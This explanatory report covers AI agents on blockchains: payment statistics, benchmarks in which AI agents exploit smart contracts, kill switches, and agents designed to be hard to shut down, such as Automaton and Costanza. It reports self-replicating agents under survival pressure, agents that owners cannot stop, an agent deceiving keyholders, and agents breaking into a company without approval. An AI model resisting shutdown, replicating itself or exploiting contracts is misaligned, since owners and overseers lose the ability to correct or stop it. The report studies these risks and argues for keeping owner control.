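Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Such payments cost the wallets' owners almost nothing because the facilitators pay the gas. The researchers estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000. Public lists rank services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to make more of them. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, although some of the largest groups were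 also winding down that month.

The internal payments could come from a company that holds wallets for many real customers and moves money between them. Even then, they would be no more evidence of independent trade than entries in a bank's own books. Of the unattributed money, only $187,861 went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue for x402. Independent trade could therefore be anywhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million, the total not shown to be fictitious. The range is wide because many legitimate sellers may be missing from the catalogue.

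In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share directly. Hodge works at TRM Labs, which analyses ledgers for compliance, and counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half of the total. That is close to the share that Ling and colleagues could not rule out, though the two studies largely cover the same payments.

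Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The looser one accepts any wallet whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Wallets that passed it paid an estimated 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million over some sixteen months. The stricter one also requires activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. Wallets that passed it paid an estimated 0.6%, or about $150,000 over the same period.

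Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a simple script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss single-purpose agents. The travel agent would fail both tests if it bought only one-cent forecasts, even if a language model chose when to buy them. A script that pays varying prices could pass. The range of 0.6% to 7.5% therefore depends on a guess about how agents behave, and the true share could lie outside it.

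Ling and colleagues found that frequent buyers from services in the catalogue made most of their payments during part of the day, as people do, while the grouped wallets paid around the clock. This timing suggests that a person was behind many of the more credible purchases, either paying directly or giving an agent a task, but payment records don't show which.

Supervising agents through their payments is difficult because, although the ledger makes it easy to trace money from a known wallet after misconduct, it doesn't show which wallets belong to agents or who is responsible for those agents. Hodge adds that existing controls suit these payments badly, because each payment is too small to trigger a check based on value, but there are so many that they would set off almost any alarm based on volume.

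### Governing agents through a ledger

Some researchers want to use ledgers to decide what agents may do, as well as to record what they have done. Existing standards are not built for this. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compared five agent protocols, including ERC-8004, and found that none was designed for making collective decisions.

ETHOS, which Chaffer and colleagues proposed in 2024, would list AI agents in a global registry and supervise them according to the risk they pose. Non-transferable tokens would record whether an agent complies with the rules, and decentralised tribunals would hear disputes. Agents would operate through legal entities with compulsory insurance, so that victims could claim compensation. Decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote through smart contracts, would do much of the governing.

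AgentCity, the 2026 design for an economy of agents, separates three powers: agents make the rules as smart contracts, conventional software carries out the work within those rules, and humans judge the results. Every agent has a human owner who answers for it, and the designers hope that agents accountable to their owners will also behave well as a group.

Both designs need a registry in which each entry is a real agent with a known owner. ERC-8004 shows how difficult that is when registration is open to everyone. If agents vote on the rules, an operator can gain votes by registering more agents. A court would also need the owner's name, which a ledger address does not provide, and Hodge notes that claims of ownership in today's registries are voluntary and unverified. Someone would have to check owners' identities before they register, which would bring back the kind of central gatekeeper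 that these designs are meant to avoid. An operator who expected to break the rules could still leave the agent unregistered, and the rules would then affect it only if services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

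## Whether smart contracts hold against capable AI

Spending caps, deposits and escrow work only if the contract that enforces them does what its programmers intended. An agent that finds a mistake in the code may be able to spend past its cap without breaking any of the contract's rules. AI models are now good at finding mistakes in code, so a contract that restrains a weak agent might fail against a stronger one.

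### How often AI agents can exploit a contract

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents a private copy of the ledger and an hour to write a program that would take money from a contract. Ten models had up to eight tries at each contract, and at least one model succeeded on 207 contracts (51%). The simulated thefts were worth $550.1 million.

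Because the models may have read about the older thefts in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 thefts that took place after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million in total. Two contracts account for 92% of that sum, so it is a poor guide to the typical contract. The size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated its code was.

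The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. All were tokens on BNB Smart Chain with published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Each model made one attempt per contract, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's attempts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw. That profit would attract few attackers, but the cost is falling. Opus 4.5 needed about two-thirds fewer model tokens for a successful exploit than Opus 4 had six months earlier.

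In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark made up mostly of smart contract flaws that human auditors had reported in competitions. Agents try to find the flaws, repair them, or drain the contracts on a simulated ledger. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. The benchmark now has 117 flaws. The first version had 120, but its exploit score was based on only 24 of them, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) judged that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

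Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*) suspected that memorization had helped the models, because about 36 of the 40 audits dated from before August 2025. They tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, close to or after the release of every model they used. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts by five agents at a profitable exploit failed.

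*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from June 2026, used 541 thefts on nine ledgers. On the 200 cases in the exploit test, GPT-5.5 captured an average of 43.7% of what the real attacker had taken. Its simulated thefts totaled $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The test gave the agents the type of flaw and the function containing it in advance. When GPT-5.5 had to identify these itself, it got both right in 37.5% of cases.

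The table gives the best scores in each test. The EVMbench row uses the first version's figures, which The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* also reported.

| Test | Found the flaw | Exploited it | Repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 405 thefts, ten models combined | Not scored | 51% | Not tested |
| EVMbench, first version | 45.6% | 72.2% | 41.5% |
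| 22 thefts from early 2026 | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| CyberChainBench, 541 thefts | 37.5% | 43.7% of the attacker's profit, with hints | 23.4%, with hints |

Differences between the tasks may explain why the zero looks inconsistent with the other results. The agents in that test got no hints and had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Those of Xiao and colleagues started each attempt with a million units of the ledger's currency, and those of Huang and colleagues knew where to look. In CyberChainBench, memory of past thefts explains little of the success at exploiting flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on thefts from before the end of the models' training and 38.8% on later ones. Its score for finding flaws fell much further, from 36.3% to 20.9%. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results probably understate what the best agents can do now.

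The researchers instructed their agents to steal, so none of the tests measures whether a travel agent instructed to plan trips would attack its own wallet. OpenAI also notes that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in EVMbench. A wallet holding $50 is hardly worth attacking, but many wallets share the same code, and a flaw in code used by 10,000 such wallets would be worth $500,000. Simple code isn't necessarily safe either. Xiao and colleagues cite a contract of below-average complexity that lost $104 million.

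### Auditing and repairing contracts

The same models can help defenders. For a few dollars, a developer can have an agent check a contract before launch, when mistakes are still easy to correct. All or nearly all of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested detected six of the 22 recent flaws, so a routine check might have prevented those thefts. But no agent found more than 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench. The developer has to find every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one, and OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop looking after they find the first.

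Repairing a contract is harder still. The best repair score in CyberChainBench was 23.4%, even though the agents were told what the flaw was and had access to the original attack. A repair has to block the attack while letting ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept ordinary transactions working in only 1.1% of cases.

Audits also go out of date. A contract that passes an audit by the best model of 2026 may still hold money in 2028, when attackers will have better models and the code may be the same.

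### What a proof of the code covers

Formal verification offers stronger protection than testing. Someone writes down a property that the contract should have, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always has it. The proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test.

Suppose a wallet records t, the number of dollars an agent has spent today. Each day starts with t = 0. The wallet allows a payment of x dollars only if t + x ≤ 5, and then adds x to t. Since t starts at 0 and no allowed payment can raise it above 5, it never exceeds 5, no matter how intelligent the agent is or what payments it requests, in any order.

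Suppose the programmer added a function that resets t to zero but forgot to restrict who can call it. The statement "t never exceeds 5" is still true, and the proof still passes. But the agent can spend $5, reset the total, and repeat until the wallet is empty. The property should have been that no more than $5 leaves the wallet in a day, and trying to prove this would have exposed the mistake. A person has to check that the specification matches what the owner wants, because the proof only shows that the code meets the specification.

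Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much expert work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Some of these proofs are narrow. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that they compute the right answer. Smart contracts are usually shorter than other software, so they are good candidates for such proofs.

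A proof also does not cover anything outside the code. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.78 million loss at the lending service Moonwell after someone misconfigured an oracle. Developers cannot verify the agent itself this way either. Xia and colleagues note that developers can check a program with fixed rules against its specification, but that current proof systems cannot do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters. The practical approach is to prove properties only of the small contract around the model.

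### Contracts that nobody can change

If nobody can change a contract's code or settings, the agent cannot loosen its own limits, even if it steals a key or deceives an administrator. But people cannot repair the contract or stop it either. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier argues that a human process is a security feature, and calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" for leaving it out.

The two new flaws that Xiao and colleagues reported illustrate the problem. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days later an attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000. The developers of the other contract did not reply. An anonymous volunteer got the money out and returned it to its owners, but other owners cannot rely on the same luck.

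Many developers split a contract in two so that they can repair it later. Users deal with a proxy, a small contract at a permanent address that passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to new rules. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, 153 (28%) used a proxy. Marino and Juels (2026) claim in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that even a contract's creator cannot alter its code. With a proxy, the old code does stay unchanged, but a creator who holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to a different contract. Users then have to trust the holder of that key, who could remove a spending cap or take all the money.

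This is a mild problem for a personal wallet, because the owner can hold the key and loses only their own money by misusing it. It is much harder for a contract that holds the deposits of hundreds of hosts or the escrow payments of thousands of clients, because somebody has to hold the key for all of them.

### Pauses, delays, shared keys and kill switches

A pause function lets a keyholder suspend a contract without changing its rules. Because it is quick and reversible, it is the most useful response to an attack in progress. It also gives the keyholder power over everyone's money, and the keyholder could demand a payment to release it. The developer has to decide what the pause covers. If it stops challenges against dishonest hosts but not withdrawals, a cheat can leave with the deposit, but if it stops both, honest hosts cannot get their money out.

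A time delay makes upgrades wait, perhaps for seven days, so users can inspect the new code and withdraw if they dislike it, provided that somebody is watching. The delay also applies to repairs. Because the pending repair is public, an attacker can compare it with the old code and find the flaw. A seven-day delay would have been too long for the contract that lost $1,000 after four days. Developers can avoid this problem by letting a keyholder pause the contract immediately while the repair waits.

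Sharing the upgrade key among several people makes it harder to steal. Suppose any three of five keyholders can approve an upgrade, and an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others. The chance of obtaining at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key. However, any three keyholders acting together control upgrades and can block a repair by refusing to approve it. If one key is enough to pause the contract, the attacker has a 41% chance of gaining that ability, but an unnecessary pause does much less damage than a malicious upgrade. Requiring one key for a pause and three for an upgrade is therefore reasonable.

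The calculation fails if the keyholders all work in the same office, use the same software or are fooled by the same email. A capable agent that cannot find a flaw in the code may have more success writing to the keyholders to deceive them. Julian Ma of the Ethereum research group EthLabs, interviewed in The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026), expects AI to attack social systems as well as technical ones in the near future.

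A kill switch ends a contract permanently, ideally after returning the money. Marino and Juels propose kill switches as one safeguard against agents that use contracts to cause harm. Whoever holds the switch can destroy a service that many people depend on, so it needs at least as much protection as an upgrade key. The switch also has to be in the contract from the start, and an agent that launches a fraudulent contract has no reason to include one. A working kill switch stops the contract but doesn't stop the agent that launched it.

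### Control of the validators

Even a flawless contract depends on the validators that run it. A few hostile validators should not be able to block a transaction, but Marino and Juels acknowledge that whoever controls most of a ledger's computers could halt or control its transactions. An attacker with that control could not forge the owner's signature, but could block the owner's order to revoke the agent's key while letting the agent's payments through. For the travel agent with a $5 daily cap, each day of obstruction could cost the owner up to another $5.

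Nobody would take over Ethereum to interfere with one contract, but the danger is greater for contracts that hold large sums on small ledgers, or on ledgers where a few validators have most of the power. Xia and colleagues point to known takeover risks on networks such as EOSIO, Steem and TRON, where holders of the currency elect the validators. Control by a majority might also be the only way to stop a harmful contract that has no kill switch, though the majority could use it to stop harmless contracts too.

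Ethereum's developers had planned to make censorship harder in an upcoming upgrade. According to The Block, EthLabs withdrew that feature in December 2026 to free up capacity for a more basic problem, the cryptography behind the signatures.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

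Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts use elliptic-curve signatures, which are secure only if nobody can calculate a private key from the matching public key. An attacker who could calculate the private key of the travel agent's owner could sign as the owner. The wallet contract would accept the signature, letting the attacker raise the cap or withdraw the money. Shared upgrade keys and pause keys would be vulnerable too. A proof of the contract's code would not help, because the proof relies on the assumption that only the owner can produce the owner's signature.

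The joint statement does not show that anyone can do this, and the companies do not mention ledgers or elliptic curves. They say that the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses, which suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key methods. Those methods include elliptic curves, but also others such as RSA.

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, has guessed at the details. The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) quotes his view that AI has found a faster attack on elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer, and his warning that this is speculation. Breaking an elliptic-curve key should take about 2^128 steps, but under one of Drake's guesses it would take about 2^85, roughly nine trillion times fewer. That would still be extremely expensive, so attackers would start with the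 richest accounts. Drake told people with less than $10 million that they did not need to act yet. Ma, however, sees no reason to believe that anything is broken at the moment.

Some of the alarm came from a separate discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic published on 30 November. Two of the post-quantum standards rely on these problems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts consider the attack far short of breaking either standard. Anthropic and OpenAI say that it is unrelated to the weaknesses in their joint statement. Today's Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures do not use lattices, so the attack does not threaten them, but it could matter when ledgers choose a replacement, because lattices are one of the options.

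Drake has proposed moving Ethereum fully to new cryptography by December 2028, while EthLabs wants to finish in 2027. Until then, he advises companies that hold large sums to hide their public keys by moving to a fresh address after every payment. That would be awkward for an agent that pays for forecasts all day from the same wallet.

Contracts that nobody can change also complicate the move. The owner of an upgradeable wallet can replace its signature check unless an attacker has already worked out the upgrade key. The owner of a fixed wallet has to transfer the money to a new one before the old signatures become unsafe. If a fixed contract holds many people's deposits, each depositor has to withdraw in time, and the first attacker to break the signatures can take the deposits of anyone who has lost their key or forgotten about the money.

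## Agents built so that no one can switch them off

A contract that nobody can change can also put an agent's money beyond its operator's reach. In the travel agent's wallet, the owner's key can cancel the agent's key, but if the owner had no key, the same contract would protect the agent's budget from the owner. An enclave that proves to customers which program is running also hides that program's secrets from the person renting the machine. A deposit that discourages a host from cheating an agent's customers can also discourage it from abandoning the agent. x402 lets software pay for a server without a bank account.

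*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can obtain and spend enough resources to keep itself running without continuing human involvement. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) distinguishes autonomous agents, which act without constant supervision but which somebody may still be able to take over, from sovereign agents, whose decisions no higher power can override. The travel agent may be autonomous, but it is not sovereign, because its owner can stop it.

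### Keys, bills and machines

Claims that an agent is independent often conflate three properties: holding its own keys, paying for its own computing, and running where no single party can stop it. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, developers at Nous Research, a company that trains open models, describe an agent whose email and Twitter passwords and wallet key stayed in a secure enclave that the developers could not access. Anyone could check the enclave's attestation against the public code, which made it hard for a person to pose as the AI. But an enclave does not stop the machine's owner from turning off the power, and Twitter could still suspend the account. If the only copy of a wallet key is in an enclave that shuts down for good, the money in the wallet is lost.

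For an agent to pay its own way, Qu and colleagues require its expected revenue over some period to at least equal its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

An agent that earns $10 a day on average and spends $8 meets this condition, but a bad month could still empty its wallet, so it also needs savings. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent tied to one host stops when that host closes its account, however much money the agent has.

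An agent that can start copies of itself on other machines can survive the loss of any single host. The group can persist if copies appear faster than hosts shut them down, but a group that begins with one agent may still die out early by chance. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate of three a month, and hosts shut each copy down at an average rate of two a month. If these events are independent, a group that begins with one agent has a two-thirds chance of eventually dying out, and one that begins with five has a 13% chance. The events are not independent if every copy rents its model from the same company. Hu and colleagues describe this dependence as a kill switch, since banning one account or withdrawing the model can halt the agent immediately. Using a model with downloadable weights removes that switch, but somebody still has to supply the hardware.

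An agent that no one can switch off need not disobey anyone. In *On the Loose* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball separates "rogue" agents from "sovereign" ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any human's approval, which made them rogue. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down. A sovereign agent may do exactly what its designer intended, but the designer has no way to shut it down.

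### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in June 2024, is the usual example of an agent that got rich by itself. Hu and colleagues describe it as independently managing its X account and crypto wallet. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, built it by training a version of the open model Llama 70B on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. It wrote absurd and provocative posts about how ideas spread.

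The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered the chatbot Truth Terminal a grant. According to the Daily Dot (2024), the chatbot replied with a budget that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also suggested a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, crypto traders launched a token called GOAT in response to the chatbot's posts, and the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal rose in value to more than $1 million.

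Ayrey had much more control than this story suggests. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* reported that he reviewed the posts and released them selectively. In Zarinah Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, which calls him the "human operator", he confirmed that he had a large role. The model produced several possible continuations of a text, and he chose which to follow. The interview describes the chatbot as having "limited autonomy" to post, so it may have posted some things without him, but it did not run the account alone.

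The Daily Dot could not establish whether the bitcoin had gone to the chatbot or to Ayrey, or whether the chatbot used the wallet at all. Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. A ledger records that the wallet's key signed those transfers, but not whether a person or a program used the key.

Truth Terminal is therefore not good evidence for any of the three properties. It attracted money, but nobody has shown that it held the key or paid its own bills. Ayrey could also switch it off. In the interview, he recalls early output containing a complaint that he turned the model off when he had finished playing with it.

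### Automaton

In February 2026 the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen released Automaton, a program for running agents that are meant to support themselves financially. Wen's project, Conway Research, describes it in *Automaton* as "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". He named the project after the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns.

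On its first run, an automaton creates an Ethereum wallet and starts following an instruction from the person who launched it. It can operate a Linux computer, register web domains, publish services and make payments. As its money runs down, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

The launch page went further, stating that the first automaton "is running. It is earning. It is improving," as quoted in *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

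In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running. He was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. This shows strong demand for computing, but it doesn't show that the agents could earn enough to pay for it. Wen would not identify the profitable strategies because, he said, successful traders also keep theirs secret. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the strategies are profitable. David Christopher of Bankless, a sympathetic observer, wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the experiment's ability to deliver at scale was "yet to be verified".

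**Self-modification.** An automaton can edit its own source code and install new tools, and it logs the changes for its creator to inspect. It does not retrain the language model that makes its decisions. Much of its improvement comes from people. Wen described automatons checking GitHub for new versions and upgrading to newer models when companies release them.

A successful automaton is meant to replicate by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing instructions for a "child". The software includes code for this, but at launch the web page described reproduction only as something the first automaton would do "when it succeeds". A copy funded by a human creator would show that the code works, but not that an agent can support offspring from its earnings.

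In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* (2026), a developer in Poland reports giving a different agent 21.50 USDC and telling it to cover its own costs. After a month it had 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11, while its server cost roughly $300. The agent was competent at bounty work, making 50 submissions with no rejections and winning first place twice, once against 128 people. But all its income came from bounties that people had posted, and it never found a customer for its own services.

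Few other sellers were finding customers either. The developer counted 15,155 services in an x402 registry on 21 August 2026. Together they had taken in about $32,000 in 30 days, 68% of it through a single gift card service, and the median service earned two cents a month. One agent's failure does not show that a better one would fail, and the developer was asking for $8,000 to continue the study. Still, anyone can look up the agent's wallet balance, which is better evidence than Wen has offered. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article in the name of Fortune Cat, an Automaton-style agent on Wen's servers, says that the agent had about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours, but this does not show that the agent earned the money.

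Automaton also has obvious places where someone could stop it. Each agent creates its own wallet key but normally keeps it on an ordinary rented computer, where whoever controls the machine could probably read it. The agents rent their computers and models through Conway Cloud, Wen's own service. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous analysis on the exchange OKX, compares the program to a robot's body that anyone may copy, and the cloud service to a closed life-support system. The supported models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so Anthropic or OpenAI could cut off agents that relied on them. Copying itself does not protect an agent from being stopped while parent and child use the same service. A developer could connect the open code to other suppliers, but would have to replace the parts that Conway provides.

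Automaton's limits on behaviour are weaker than a smart contract's. Its "constitution" ranks avoiding harm above survival and requires an agent to stop existing rather than cause harm. The file is protected from the agent's edits, but a model still has to interpret it. The project's description also says that an agent close to running out of money should be "seeking any path to revenue". These instructions are compatible if the model always puts the constitution first, but the pressure to earn is strongest when honest work has failed to bring in enough money. Anyone who downloads the code can also remove the constitution before launching an agent.

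### Costanza

In May 2026, Andrew Russell (username aruss) announced *Costanza* on Hacker News as an agent that "can't be turned off". It gives money to charity. Russell made the agent harmless so that people could see how the system around it works, and warned that the same system could run agents that do almost anything.

Costanza's money is in a smart contract on Base. The contract hires someone to run the agent's language model every day.

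1. The contract announces a job, which is to run its model, Hermes 4 70B, once. People bid for the work in a reverse auction, in which the lowest price wins.
2. The winner has a bond at stake and loses it by failing to deliver.
3. The winner runs the model on a computer with an Intel enclave and an Nvidia GPU in protected mode, then submits the decision with an attestation that the agreed program produced it.
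4. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the decision and pays the winner.

The design removes the need for a permanent operator. A different person can run the model each day, even a stranger, because the attestation is meant to prevent whoever wins the job from substituting their own decision. The agent also needs no secret key to its savings. The contract holds them and releases money only in response to an accepted decision, so if one machine is lost, the agent loses at most a day's work.

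An opponent could try to stop Costanza by winning the auction every day and never running the model. The bond makes this expensive because it rises by 10% with each missed day. If it starts at $100 and compounds without a ceiling, blocking the agent costs about $950 in lost bonds for a week, $16,400 for a month and $5.3 million for 90 days. At that rate, even a rich opponent could afford to block the agent only temporarily.

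The same rule could make it harder to recover from an innocent failure. After 30 missed days, an honest bidder would have to risk a bond of about $1,750 for a job that might pay a few dollars. The bidder would get the bond back after doing the work, but could lose it because of a power cut or a software fault. Unless the contract lowers the bond again, this risk might deter honest bidders from taking the job that would end a long interruption.

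The model can only donate money, invest it, change the commission for referrals, or do nothing. These limits matter because donors can send the model messages with their money, so anyone with a little ether can try to manipulate it. A manipulated model might donate or invest badly, or set the commission too high, but the contract gives it no way to attack a computer or hire an assassin. The losses would be limited to money that people had already given to the agent. Russell says that the worst result is a suboptimal donation, which slightly understates the risk.

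### How Costanza could stop

Russell says that even he cannot turn Costanza off. "Unstoppable" in this sense means that nobody can order the agent to stop, though it could still stop running.

Costanza needs money for each day's run. If a run costs $5 and the contract holds $500, the agent can last 100 days without new income, provided it gives nothing away. Each donation it makes shortens that time. It could receive more donations or make money on its investments, but it does not sell a service. The contract pays for the agent's computing, but whether the agent supports itself depends on how one regards reliance on gifts, even though no single donor has to keep giving.

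Costanza also needs bidders. Nobody has to take the job, and people will probably stop bidding if the payment falls below the price of renting suitable hardware. Donors and bidders could therefore end Costanza by losing interest, without coordinating or meaning to.

The hardware is a more concentrated weakness because, when Russell described the system, the contract accepted only one cloud configuration and he still approved new machines himself. If the cloud company withdrew that configuration, bidders might have no computer that could produce an acceptable attestation, and Russell could let the agent lapse by declining to approve a replacement. The agent would then depend on his cooperation, although this is not an off switch, because he cannot use it whenever he likes.

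Whoever can approve machines may also be able to influence what the agent does. If they can approve its software too, they could choose a program that always recommends their favourite charity. An attacker could do something similar with a stolen attestation key, like those the TEE.fail attack extracted from Intel's enclaves. In either case, the contract would still permit only the four actions.

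Russell could give up the power of approval or share it with others. That would make Costanza harder to stop, but also harder to repair if Intel discovered a flaw in the approved machines. Although Costanza is hard to stop deliberately, it could still stop if it had too few donors or if a cloud company changed its catalogue.

### Persistence and scope

Persistence is how hard an agent is to stop, and scope is what it can do while it runs. The travel agent and the three agents described here have very different combinations of the two.

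| Agent | Holds its own keys | Pays for its own computing | Who could stop it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent with a capped wallet | Has a limited key that the owner can cancel | No | Its owner or its host | Payments to three services |
| Truth Terminal | Not shown | Not shown | Ayrey | Posts, many of which Ayrey selected |
| Automaton | Creates its own, on a rented computer | Claimed | Conway Research; model companies in many cases | Almost anything software can do online |
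| Costanza | Needs none; a contract holds the money | Yes, mainly from donations | No one by a simple order; several parties by withdrawing support | Four financial actions |

Automaton has the widest scope but could lose its servers at any time, while Costanza can do very little but is much harder to stop. Costanza's designer could have kept the same four actions and added an off switch, but donors would then have had to trust whoever held the switch. He could also have kept the auction and bond and let the model do far more. Russell says the same framework could support agents that rewrite their own weights, launch their own contracts or hire people.

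Costanza's narrow scope makes it less persistent in one respect. It cannot write software or search for a new host, so it cannot recover on its own if its approved machines disappear. Qu and colleagues reserve their highest level of self-sovereignty for agents that can also adapt their own tools and strategies as conditions change. That ability would make Costanza less dependent on Russell but give it many more ways to cause harm.

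A contract that limits an agent to a short list of actions is useful only if those actions have limited effects. Truth Terminal mainly wrote posts, but traders reacted by creating a token and bidding up its price. If an agent can address the public, people may do things for it that its own software cannot. Allowing an agent to donate to an approved charity is therefore safer than allowing it to message anyone.

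Designers need to choose the permitted actions especially carefully when an agent has no off switch, because nobody can correct the list after launch. The list also depends entirely on the designer's good intentions. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that, when told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, launches a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. They warn that if the agent were also decentralised, there might be no way to take down the agent or the scheme, and no clear way to confiscate the money or prosecute anyone. Costanza cannot launch such a scheme because its contract does not offer that action, but another designer could use the same auction and bond to keep an agent running even if it can launch one.

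## The arguments for and against open-ended autonomy

Costanza has no off switch, and Automaton can do almost anything online. An agent with open-ended autonomy would have both properties. It would choose its own tasks, earn and spend its own money, and keep running even if everyone who knew about it wanted it to stop. Some people want to build such agents, but several of their reasons support only a more limited kind of autonomy.

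### Wen's case for "write access"

Sigil Wen announced Automaton on 17 February 2026 as the technology that "finally gives AI write access to the world". In computing, write access lets a program change a file rather than only read it. A language model can explain how to rent a server but usually can't rent one, because the hosting company wants a person to open an account. In a manifesto quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Wen predicts that agents will soon outnumber human users of the internet by orders of magnitude. He expects a new internet whose end user is AI.

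Autonomy could also have a practical benefit, because an agent that earned money could pay its own running costs. Bankless explains that an always-on agent wakes at set intervals to look for work and runs up a model charge each time, so an owner who leaves one running overnight can get an unexpectedly large bill. Wen's cloud service takes stablecoins and requires no account or identity check, so the agent could use it without waiting for a person to sign up.

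These reasons justify giving an agent a wallet, but not taking away the owner's key. The travel agent with a $5 daily cap already has write access. It could also sell its plans, and its owner could pay for the server from the proceeds. Under Automaton, however, an agent stops running if it doesn't earn enough. David Christopher of Bankless observes that this makes survival, rather than completing tasks, the goal of the design. He finds that concerning because of how far models already go to avoid being turned off.

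The technology executive Nader Dabit defended the project as an experiment, arguing that most of the people who moved crypto forward did so by releasing something weird before anyone understood why it mattered. That is a fair argument for experiments that people can end when they go badly, but a much weaker one for an agent designed to copy itself and keep running after its creator loses interest. Christopher wants more such experiments in controlled settings and suggests that Ethereum develop a sandbox for them. Researchers could then test whether the pressure to earn makes agents behave worse, without putting anyone outside the sandbox at risk.

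### Xu's economy of peers

Xu (*The Agent Economy*, 2026) makes a more systematic case for agents as "economic peers" of humans. Agents today depend on a person to hold their bank account, keys or legal identity, which Xu argues makes them tools instead of participants. Ledgers could end this dependence in three ways. Anyone who generates a key can open an account, so an agent needs no passport. Smart contracts can hold a payment and release it on proof of the work, so an agent that nobody can sue can still make a binding deal. And fees can be low enough for very small payments, whereas a card processor's minimum charge of about 30 cents is 300 times the price of a model call that costs a tenth of a cent.

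A capped wallet provides all three benefits and still lets the owner cancel the agent's key. Xu's argument about scale is harder to answer. Xu is right that people cannot approve each payment when millions of agents make them in fractions of a second, but this doesn't mean that owners should lose the power to intervene. They can set limits in advance, let keys expire unless somebody renews them, and review only the exceptions.

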